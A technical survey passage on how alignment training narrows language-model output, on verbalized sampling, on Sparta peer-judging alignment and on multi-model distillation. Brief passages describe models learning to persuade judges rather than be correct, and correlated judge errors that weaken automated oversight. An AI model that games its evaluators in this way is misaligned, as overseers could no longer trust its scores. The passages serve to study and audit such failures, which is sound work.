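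West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used tasks that reward unpredictability to compare Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four further-trained versions of each. In one test, they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 replies per model. The base models' replies were fairly close to an even spread. The further-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their replies were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread. The base models also produced 7 most often, so the later training exaggerated an existing tendency. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on this test.

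Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals more even, but this is misleading because the evenness came from the aligned models avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and only about 0.15% of the time do they contain none. For every aligned model, zero repeats was the most common result.

West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two aligned versions, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics and never the one judged most pleasant. Readers' overall preferences had a weak positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). This fits the idea that preference labels do little to reward originality, although four topics are a small sample. One of the base model's poems was the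 overall favorite on its topic, but their typical rank was between tenth and eleventh out of 15.

Alignment can also damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that pre-trained models are often well calibrated and that training on human feedback can undo this by shifting probability towards the more likely answers. *Modular Pluralism* found a related pattern on moral dilemmas. Aligned models put most of their probability on one action, whether the case was clear or ambiguous. They did better than unaligned models on the clear cases, where this was appropriate, but were overconfident and did worse on the ambiguous ones.

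The effect can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the prompt asked for an even choice among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the gap between the top two logits was over 14, which makes the leading option more than a million times as likely as the next. Raising the temperature divides every logit by the same number before the program calculates probabilities, but a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents can therefore get the same opinion repeatedly instead of a population's range of opinions.

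*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared the variety of models' output with that of a target set of texts and found that the output varied too little in some cases and too much in others, depending on the model and the dataset. A study that measures variety without a target can't distinguish these cases.

### How much of the loss comes from human feedback

Tülu 3 helps separate the causes because its developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples, applied DPO to preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from these checkpoints, and West and Potts had the same models play two games.

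In rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Perfectly random play would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second. All the models have 70 billion parameters.

| Stage | Variety of poems | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
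|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 20.8% | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | 10.8% | −34.0 | −30.2 |

Fine-tuning on examples accounts for 71% of the total loss from the base model to the DPO model on poems, 55% on hide and seek and 33% on rock paper scissors. Preference training adds to the narrowing, but on poems and hide and seek more than half of it happened before preference training began.

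The poem figure probably overstates the harm done by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured variety by how dissimilar the poems' embeddings were, so off-topic text counts as varied. Base models often go off topic, so some of the drop may come from the model learning to stick to the task. This objection applies less to the games, because a move is either predictable or not.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that reached a different conclusion about which training stage reduces variety. Fine-tuning on examples preserved it, and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. But these questions are about common falsehoods, so consistent answers are desirable if they are true. The studies may also disagree partly because they measure variety differently. *Attributing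 Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the spread of next-token probabilities from the variety of finished answers, and finds that fine-tuning on examples and training on rewards affect the two differently.

The data used for fine-tuning also matters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning does not inherently narrow output and can raise or lower variety towards the target. A developer who fine-tunes on answers written by an aligned model could therefore pass on the effects of human feedback without using any preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the fixed formatting around chat messages restricted creativity.

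### Training on automatically checked answers

One way to test whether human preferences are the only cause of narrowing is to train a model without them and see whether its range still shrinks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models trained with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most experiments used mathematics problems and base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

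The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

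Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from 96% to 50%.

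With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing therefore explains little of the difference on those problems.

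The concentration formula does not predict this loss. All correct answers earn the same reward, so an ideal solution with β = 0.1 would raise a 2% success rate to 99.8%. In practice, training uses a limited number of attempts, often eight per problem. At a success rate of 2%, all eight fail 85% of the time, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts per problem helped slightly. Raising the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's did not close the gap, and adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model made the score at 128 attempts much worse.

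Some researchers reject the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods in use at the time and suggest that better exploration or longer training might change the result. Their experiments do show that narrowing can occur even when a program replaces the human raters.

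### When narrowing is useful

Much of the narrowing is deliberate. Somebody who asks for the boiling point of water wants the right answer every time, and a company wants its model to refuse a dangerous request every time. A model that wrote a harmful answer once in a hundred tries would be more varied but less safe. West and Potts acknowledge that poor play in games of bluff may be good for safety, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings. Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on examples is necessary to make a model follow instructions.

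Similar answers to creative requests matter more when people see many of them. Someone who asks for one joke about coffee loses nothing if everyone else gets the same joke, but repetition is a problem for a teacher who receives 30 similar stories or a developer who uses a model's output as training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 mathematics questions generated one at a time, average accuracy across three tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6%. Fine-tuning on questions from a prompt designed to increase variety raised it to 36.1%.

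### Recovering variety within one model

That prompt asks for five responses with a probability for each, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling. They reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a list that resembles what the base model learned. On the Tülu model after DPO, the method raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two thirds of the base model's level. The aligned model had evidently kept much of its range, although the ordinary prompt did not elicit it.

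Human readers also noticed a difference. They rated pairs of texts from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

| Text | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities, which mattered more for poems and stories. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models, according to a judge model that was also one of the models tested. The prompt also generates five answers even when the user needs only one.

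*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks a model to give probabilities with its answers, had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all possible answers. On questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 responses when given the simple request, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. But the original prompt put its instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and the simple request covered only 76.3% when it was placed there too. Most of the difference therefore came from where the instruction appeared. When the instruction was in the user's message, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% but slightly raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Listing correct answers is a different task from writing stories,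 so these results don't contradict the human ratings.

Developers can also change the training, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do so. DivPO selects good but rare answers for preference training, CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs. These methods act on concentration and on the bias towards familiar text, but they don't settle disagreements between people, since five very different answers may all appeal to the same majority.

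Changing a model's training requires access to its weights, but anyone can try a new prompt. Developers who have the weights from before and after alignment can also average them to recover some of the lost abilities.

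## Training models by competition and peer judging

Preference training needs a judgement about which of two answers is better. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers let language models supply them. In the simplest version, a model grades its own answers. In Sparta Alignment, a 2025 method, two models from a pool answer the same prompt, the rest of the pool grades the answers, and every model trains on the result. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters.

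### Why self-judging goes wrong

Models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, a bias researchers call self-preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges also give higher scores to models similar to themselves. It measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance.

When a model only compares its own answers with each other, a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out because every answer receives it, but its other biases still do harm. If it scores the kind of text it is most likely to write higher, its most typical answer wins, and training makes that answer even more likely. If it has learned something false, it will favour answers that repeat the falsehood. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) warns that such labelling errors can compound from one round of training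 to the next, and proposes training the model to do well under the worst set of preferences within a fixed distance of the recorded ones. This guards against errors up to the chosen size, but a consistent bias could affect enough labels to exceed it.

A single model's answers also tend to resemble one another, as *Artificial Hivemind* found for open-ended requests. In preference training, a model learns from the difference between a better and a worse answer, so it learns little from two that are nearly identical. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, found that the two answers in a preference pair had an average similarity of 0.925 when one model wrote both, and 0.710 when they came from a pool of models.

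### Training one model against itself

Jiang and colleagues compared Sparta with four methods that train a single model. In self-rewarding, the model writes several answers to a prompt, ranks them, and trains on the ranking with DPO. Meta-rewarding adds a step in which the model grades its own judgements, to improve its judging. Both methods work without outside information but have no way to correct an error that the model doesn't recognize.

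SPIN, a form of self-play fine-tuning, needs reference answers that the developer trusts, called gold answers. It trains the model to tell each gold answer from one that the model's previous version wrote. The gold answer is always the better of the two, so no judge is necessary. The model has nothing left to learn once it can't tell its own answers from the gold ones.

SPPO (self-play preference optimization) needs an outside reward model to estimate how often each of the language model's answers would beat the others. Training then favours the likely winners. The aim is to approach a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. The reward model is usually trained on human preference data, so SPPO needs fewer new labels but still depends on human feedback.

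### How Sparta Alignment works

Every model starts with the same reputation, a number that sets how much its judgements count. One round with a pool of ten models goes as follows.

1. Pick a prompt and a first model at random.
2. Choose an opponent. With a probability of 0.6 it is any other model in the pool. Otherwise it is one of the five models closest in reputation to the first, because an even match should give a more informative comparison.
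3. Have both models answer the prompt.
4. Have each of the other eight models score both answers out of ten, and average the scores, weighted by the judges' reputations.
5. Raise the winner's reputation and lower the loser's.
6. Save the two answers as a preference pair, with the winning answer marked as better.
7. After 1,000 prompts, train every model on all the saved pairs with DPO. The trained models begin the next round.

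If judge k has reputation R_k and gives an answer the score s_k, the average in step 4 is

s̄ = Σ(R_k × s_k) / ΣR_k

The two models in a duel never judge it, so neither can directly favor its own answer. Each model competes in only about 200 of the 1,000 duels, so about 800 of the pairs it trains on contain only other models' answers. A model gains influence as a judge by writing answers that its peers like, and the program never checks whether the model's judgements are right.

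Step 5 uses this formula, where "own" is the model whose reputation R is changing:

R_new = R_own + κ × (s̄_own − s̄_opponent) × tanh(σ_own) × max(|Φ(z_own) − Φ(z_opponent)|, ε)

z_own = (R_own − R_opponent) / √(σ_own² + σ_opponent²)

The scaling factor κ sets the size of reputation changes. σ is the standard deviation of a model's recent reputation changes, and tanh turns it into a number below 1, so a stable reputation changes less. Φ converts z into the estimated chance of winning. The small number ε keeps the last factor from reaching zero.

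### A worked reputation update

Suppose two models have reputations of 10 and 8, both deviations are 1, κ is 1, and the stronger model wins by 1.5 points. Then z is 2/√2 = 1.41 for the stronger model and −1.41 for the weaker one. The corresponding values of Φ are 0.921 and 0.079, which differ by 0.843. Since tanh(1) is 0.762, the change is

1.5 × 0.762 × 0.843 = 0.96

The winner rises to 10.96 and the loser falls to 7.04.

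Jiang and colleagues write that the last factor gives a larger gain for defeating a stronger opponent, but the printed formula takes the absolute difference between the two chances of winning, which is 0.843 whichever model wins. If the weaker model wins by 1.5 points, it also gains 0.96. The paper's appendix adds a rule for reducing some judges' influence but nothing that rewards upsets. A follow-up paper, *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), prints the same absolute difference. The code released with *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* may calculate the update differently. Its default settings differ from the paper's, with a scaling factor that starts at 10 and falls to 5.

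A rule that rewards upsets could replace the last factor with the winner's estimated chance of losing. The table compares the two rules for a win by 1.5 points, with ε = 0.01, the value Hahn and colleagues chose.

| Winner and loser before the duel | Gain under the printed formula | Gain under a rule that rewards upsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 beats 8 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 8 beats 10 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 9 beats 9 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

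The difference affects which models gain influence. Suppose the stronger model wins 92% of its duels against the weaker one, the rate expected from its reputation, and every win is by 1.5 points. Under the rule that rewards upsets, its many small gains and few large losses cancel, so its reputation stays the same. Under the printed formula, it gains about 0.8 points per duel on average, although it is doing no better than expected. The deviation term slows this growth, because a model that gains steadily has a small deviation and therefore gets smaller updates. Hahn and colleagues also set a minimum reputation to stop weak models from falling too far.

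### The experiment and its results

Jiang and colleagues made the pool by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on ten sets of instruction data. They ran eight rounds of 1,000 prompts for each of 12 datasets. The table shows seven of these datasets. The third column gives the best result from the four methods that train one model.

| Dataset | Best starting model | Best single-model method | Sparta |
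|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (following instructions, out of 10) | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| COM² (common sense, out of 10) | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
| MedQA (medical examination questions) | 59.9% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.8% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| MATH, hard problems | 19.9% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Knowledge Crosswords (linked facts) | 55.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| NormAd, country version (cultural norms) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.8% |

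Sparta had the best score on nine of the 12 datasets and tied for the best on a tenth. Jiang and colleagues mark five of its leads over the alternatives as statistically significant. On hard MATH problems, Sparta correctly answered about 16 more of the 1,269 questions than the best starting model, and two or three more than SPPO. SPIN, which scored highest on Knowledge Crosswords, had the advantage of training on gold answers.

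Sparta's reported average lead of 7% matches its average relative lead over the best alternative on the seven reasoning, instruction-following and truthfulness datasets where it came first. But Alpaca and COM² account for most of that lead. On the other five datasets, which have fixed scoring rules, the average lead is about 2%.

For Alpaca and COM², Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from outside the pool, scored each answer against a reference answer. This is better than letting the pool grade its own final test, but the outside judge may share the pool's biases. Jiang and colleagues found that the pool's judges consistently marked shorter answers as worse even when the final answer was the same, which trained the models to write longer answers. In at least one of their published examples, however, the more concise answer won. If Gemini also favors longer answers, some of the gain on Alpaca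 reflects length.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how this can happen. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, a starting model added its own questions about other breeds before naming the Chihuahua. After training, the model named the Chihuahua at once and went on for several sentences, adding that some "non-breed dogs", including the Italian Greyhound and the Silky Terrier, are even smaller. Both are recognized breeds and are larger than a Chihuahua. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless praise the answer as accurate and thorough.

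Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in an unfamiliar format, which could raise scores considerably without adding any knowledge. For Alpaca, COM², MedQA and the mathematics tests, Jiang and colleagues left out the chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround a user's message. Without them, a model is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. On one medical question, a starting model extended the list of options from F to J. All the methods used the same format, so the format alone doesn't explain why Sparta did better than the alternatives.

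Sparta's gains in mathematics carried over between levels of difficulty. A pool trained on hard MATH problems scored 55.6% on easy ones, higher than the 53.0% of a pool trained on easy problems. Training on easy problems was less useful for medium and hard ones, where the pool averaged 29.3%, slightly below SPPO's 30.1%.

### Choosing the final model

Ten models and eight rounds produce 80 checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues tested all of them on a validation set and reported the test score of the one that did best on it. The test questions were separate, so this selection doesn't directly inflate the result. Although the training uses no gold answers, the selection requires between 132 and 1,269 labelled examples, depending on the dataset.

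Reputation would be a poor substitute for a validation set. The average correlation between a model's reputation and its performance across the datasets was 0.21, so reputation accounts for about 4% of the differences in performance. Jiang and colleagues describe some correlations as strong, such as 0.52 on Knowledge Crosswords and 0.50 on hard MATH. With only ten models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

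The leading model changed between the start and end of training on four of the 12 datasets. On GSM8K, for example, the model fine-tuned on Gemini's answers led at the start, and the one fine-tuned on Open Assistant conversations led at the end.

### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated the training on four datasets.

| Version | Alpaca | COM² | MedQA | GSM8K |
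|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.12 | 6.35 | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| No reputation updates | 6.17 | 5.49 | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| No reduction of weak judges' influence | 6.63 | 6.10 | 65.1% | 78.1% |
| No random opponents | 6.04 | 5.73 | 65.4% | 77.9% |
| No preference for close matches | 6.74 | 5.96 | 65.9% | 80.4% |

Every removal lowered every score. Without reputation updates, the pool's best model on GSM8K did worse than the best starting model. This is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation between reputation and performance. Reputation might help in a way that the correlation doesn't capture, or the scores might vary a good deal between training runs. Training each version several times would help decide between these explanations. Some differences are too small to interpret, such as the 0.3 points on MedQA between the full method and the version without close matches, which amount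 to two questions.

Increasing the pool from three models to ten also raised the score by 19.1% on Alpaca, 33.1% on COM² and 6.1% on MedQA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more contestants, because each duel also had eight judges instead of one.

The diversity test kept the pool size at ten. On average over three datasets, ten different models did 18.5% better than ten copies of one model. Every pool included the best starting model, so the difference can't be due to copying a weak model. The copies could also still compete, since their answers vary.

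Training reduces this diversity because all the models learn from the same pairs. After the first round, the average embedding distance between the pool's answers was 0.178, compared with 0.129 between ten answers from a self-rewarding model. After the last round, the figures were 0.142 and 0.134. The pool's lead in variety of meaning had shrunk by more than four fifths, although its wording still varied more than the self-rewarding model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that improvement may not continue indefinitely.

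### What a round costs

In each round, eight judges score two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, so the pool writes 2,000 answers and makes 16,000 judgements, or 128,000 judgements over eight rounds. Jiang and colleagues say that generating text for training takes no more computation than in the single-model methods, since Sparta processes each prompt only twice, but that count leaves out the judging.

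Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, an answer 300 and the judging instructions another 100. Sparta then processes 800 tokens to write two answers and 8,000 to make 16 judgments, for a total of 8,800. A self-rewarding model that writes ten answers and grades each once processes 9,000, so the claim holds for that comparison. With four answers per prompt, self-rewarding would need only 3,600. Sparta also has to train ten models in every round instead of one, and then test all their checkpoints.

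### When the judges share an error

Like a majority vote, a panel of judges does little to correct errors that its members share, and Kim and colleagues found that such errors are common. All ten models in Jiang and colleagues' pool descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they probably share many of its mistakes. Using stronger models may not help much, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

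Reputation can make a shared error harder to correct. Suppose five of eight judges have learned the same falsehood and the other three know the right answer. The eight judges score one wrong answer and one right answer as follows.

| Answer | Score from each of the five | Score from each of the three | Average with equal reputations | Average with reputations of 12 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 8 | 3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
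| Right | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

With equal reputations, the right answer wins because the three informed judges have a stronger preference. If the five have reputations of 12 and the three have reputations of 8, the wrong answer wins. The five could gain that advantage by answering questions on which most judges share their error and would approve their answers. Every model, including the three that preferred the right answer, then trains on the wrong one, which makes the next panel more likely to repeat the mistake.

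The rule that reduces weak judges' influence adds to this risk. In the second round, the model with the lowest reputation gets a judging weight of zero. In the third round, the model with the second-lowest reputation gets a weight of 0.1, and the assigned weight rises by 0.1 each round, reaching 0.6 in the eighth. The reductions are permanent, even if a model's rank later improves, so a good judge that writes short answers could lose its vote after one round. Jiang and colleagues warn more generally that a biased model with a high reputation could spread its bias through the pool.

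One of their published preference pairs may show a shared error. The question asks which condition a healthy five-day-old boy who drinks only breast milk is most at risk of without supplements. Both contestants chose iron-deficiency anaemia. The judges preferred the longer explanation, and Jiang and colleagues present it as the more accurate. The right choice is almost certainly rickets, because doctors recommend vitamin D for breast-fed babies from the first days of life, while a full-term baby's iron stores last about four months. If so, the pair trained all ten models to give a fuller explanation of a wrong answer.

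### Choosing prompts as well as opponents

Sparta draws its prompts at random, so many duels use questions that teach the models little. Hahn and colleagues, some of whom also created Sparta, added a program that learns which prompts to use. After each duel, the program rates the prompt higher if the answers leave room for improvement and if the gap between their scores is close to a target, which starts wide and narrows over time. Prompts with high ratings come up more often. In one run on mathematics, the prompts' weights stayed nearly even for the first five rounds. By the end, the five highest-weighted prompts had about 1.6 times the average weight.

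Hahn and colleagues tested this on three pools of models. The first had nine, including five based on Qwen2.5-7B. The second had eight from academic projects, and the third had four recent general models. The scores are averages over 12 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Nine models | Eight models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiagent finetuning | 0.475 | 0.490 | 0.417 |
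| Sparta | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Learned choice of prompts, with DPO | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.576 |
| Learned choice of prompts, with GRPO | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.609 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. Here, each model writes four answers to a prompt, the other models score them, and training favours the answers that score above the average. Hahn and colleagues emphasize that this version beat Sparta by 2.1% to 7.4%, but the GRPO version changes both the training algorithm and the choice of prompts. The DPO version is a closer comparison with Sparta. It gained 4.6% and 1.3% on the first two pools and lost 0.5% on the third. Choosing prompts more carefully probably helps, but the change of algorithm seems to account for much of the improvement on the pool of recent models.

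The learned choice of prompts doesn't protect against shared errors and may hide them. If two models give the same wrong answer and the judges score both at 9 out of 10, the pool appears to have mastered the prompt, so the prompt gets a low rating and comes up less often.

Reputations in these experiments settled by the fourth or fifth of eight rounds, and different models led on different tasks. Hahn and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences in skill. Entrenched early winners could produce a similar pattern, so comparing reputations with scores on questions with known answers would be a better test.

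### Learning from debate and from mutual prediction

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) also trains several models on what they produce together, but through debates instead of duels. It did worse than Sparta on all three of Hahn and colleagues' pools, though the comparison may be unfair to *Multiagent Finetuning*. Hahn and colleagues' code is part of the MoCo library, and Feng and colleagues caution that MoCo adapts the ideas behind published methods, including Sparta, and does not aim to reproduce them.

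*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does without scores from a judge. Several different models answer in sequence, and the program combines their answers. It then calculates how much each model's answer helps to predict the combined one, using a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

log(probability of the combined answer given this answer / probability of the combined answer alone)

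If seeing one model's answer raises the probability of the combined answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. The program uses this value to set the size of each training update. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics tests without known correct answers, a reward model or a designated teacher. Mathematics suits this approach because right answers agree, while wrong ones often differ from each other. On a question with a popular misconception, a wrong answer would predict the other models' answers as well as a right one.

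### Testing whether the judges are still right

A model that trains against judges may learn to persuade them instead of to be right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests for this by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy judges that see no reference answer. The judges include the models themselves and models from the Llama and Gemma families. An audit then checks the trained models' answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems against an answer key that never enters a prompt or affects training. Developers who use Sparta could run a similar audit after every round. If the judges' scores rise while accuracy on the hidden key stays flat or falls, they should stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

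Developers can also deliberately look for weaknesses in the judges. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains one model, the follower, to make an ensemble of preference models disagree, while a second model, the leader, learns to resist it. On 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as format, the follower satisfied every requirement in 35.1% of cases, compared with 28.3% for a follower trained against a fixed leader. Training against a fixed leader may have let that follower cause disagreement by ignoring instructions. The comparison doesn't show whether either follower improved at following instructions during training.

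### The human input that remains

In Sparta, the pool's weighted scores replace the human labels in each preference pair, but people still influence the result in other ways. Jiang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The ten datasets they used to fine-tune it include Open Assistant, which contains conversations that volunteers wrote, and LIMA, a small set of examples that researchers picked by hand. Others contain answers from commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which were trained on human preferences. People also chose the prompts, wrote the judging instructions and supplied the answers for the validation sets.

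Sparta therefore needs no new preference labels, but its judges may have inherited biases from earlier labels. Their bias against short answers could come from human feedback, the commercial models' tendencies, or the judging instructions, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

Peer judging also does not resolve disagreement between people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that several models cover the range of human preferences better than one. That is more plausible for models that have learned from different communities than for ten variants of one model. But even with a diverse pool, the weighted average produces one winner for each prompt and every model trains towards it, so minority preferences disappear, as they do with a single reward model.

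## Distilling a group of models back into one

A composed system usually loads several models and runs more than one of them for each answer. Developers can avoid most of this overhead by running the system once, as a teacher, on a large set of prompts and training a single student model on the results. Only the student stays in use. Most tests have used students with at most 8 billion parameters, but in 2026 some companies applied a related method to models with more than 200 billion.

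### The procedure and its choices

1. Collect prompts like those the student will have to answer, and keep the test questions out of them.
2. Run the composed system on every prompt and save its answers. Where a program can check them, discard the wrong ones.
3. Choose a student, usually a member of the pool, and train it on the saved answers.
4. Compare the student with its earlier self and with the full system. Also train a second copy on answers from the best single model, to find out whether the collaboration added anything.

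Distillation saves computation only if the student answers enough questions afterwards. Suppose one model takes one unit of computation to answer a question and three debating models take six. Training the student on an answer takes about three times as much computation as one model takes to write it, so five passes take 15 units. For 10,000 prompts, the debates take 60,000 units and the training takes 150,000. Each question the student later answers takes five fewer units than a debate would, so it must answer 42,000 questions to make up for the 210,000 units used.

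The developer also has to choose what the student learns from. Text is the simplest option because any composed system produces it. The teacher's token distributions contain more information per token, but using them requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

A student that trains only on the teacher's text never learns how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for every position in it. Training then reduces the reverse divergence at each position, which is a sum over all tokens v:

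Σ student(v) × log(student(v) / teacher(v))

Swapping the student and the teacher in this formula gives the forward divergence, which training on the teacher's text reduces. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student always picks the first. The reverse divergence is log 2, or 0.69, while the forward divergence is infinite. The reverse divergence therefore penalizes a student much less for dropping good alternatives. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing in mathematics, where on-policy distillation raised the students' accuracy on a single attempt, but their chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts stayed well below the teacher's.

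### Distilling Switch Generation

In Switch Generation, a base model, its fine-tuned version and its aligned version take turns writing one answer under the control of a trained switcher. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the aligned model on answers written by the full system. Tested alone, the resulting model recovered 57.5% of the system's gain over the original aligned model.

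Feng and colleagues estimate that the distilled model takes a quarter of the resources to run, because it replaces three models and a switcher. That is accurate for memory, since each of those four has 8 billion parameters. The distilled model probably saves less time, because only one model generates text at a time in either case.

The aligned model was trained from the base model, and Feng and colleagues hoped that distillation would recover abilities that the later training had suppressed. The result fits that idea, but the gain could also have come from the way Feng and colleagues trained the switcher. They used scored examples to teach it which model to choose, so the full system's answers carried information from those scores. Fine-tuning the aligned model on its own highest-scoring answers would show how much of the gain required the other two models.

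### The Single-Multi Evolution Loop

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) repeats distillation over several rounds. In each round, the models in a pool answer a set of prompts together, then each model trains separately on the joint answers. The experiments ran for up to three rounds and kept the round with the best validation score.

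One pool contained three specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second contained three general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a third contained the official general, mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller test mixed models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The seven collaboration methods included routing, debate, averaging token distributions, and merging with DARE and TIES. Across 15 tasks, single models improved by 8.0% on average and the composed systems by 14.9%. Scores rose in 91.9% of settings.

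The systems gained partly because they started out weak. The table shows the specialist pool with a router and text-only distillation. All figures are percentages, and the last row covers 13 of the tasks.

| Task | Average member before | System before | Average member after | System after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux (general knowledge) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.4 | 79.6 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
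| MATH (harder mathematics) | 77.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 82.2 |
| TableMWP (problems about tables) | 61.9 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| BLEND (everyday cultural knowledge) | 72.2 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Average | 51.5 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

Before training, the router did slightly worse than an average member of its pool. The students still gained about five points, so they can't just have copied a more accurate teacher. On GSM8K, they finished almost 11 points above the system that first taught them.

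The training may have improved the specialists by restoring abilities they had lost. All three came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also a member of the general pool. The best model in that pool scored 81.7% on MATH before any distillation, about the same as the specialists after it. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, that model scored 32.8% and the specialists scored 33.2%. Comparing the specialists with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every task would show how much of the improvement went beyond what the original model could already do.

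The general pool is a harder test because its members differ more. For this pool, Feng and colleagues report the best member's scores on three tasks, using debate and a mixture of teachers. After the loop, the best member scored 84.3% on MATH and 35.0% on TheoremQA, while the system scored 80.1% and 32.8%. The system led only on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 36.4% to 32.3%, a difference of four of the 99 test questions. The loop had raised the best member's scores by two to three points on all three tasks, so it did more than help weak models catch up with strong ones.

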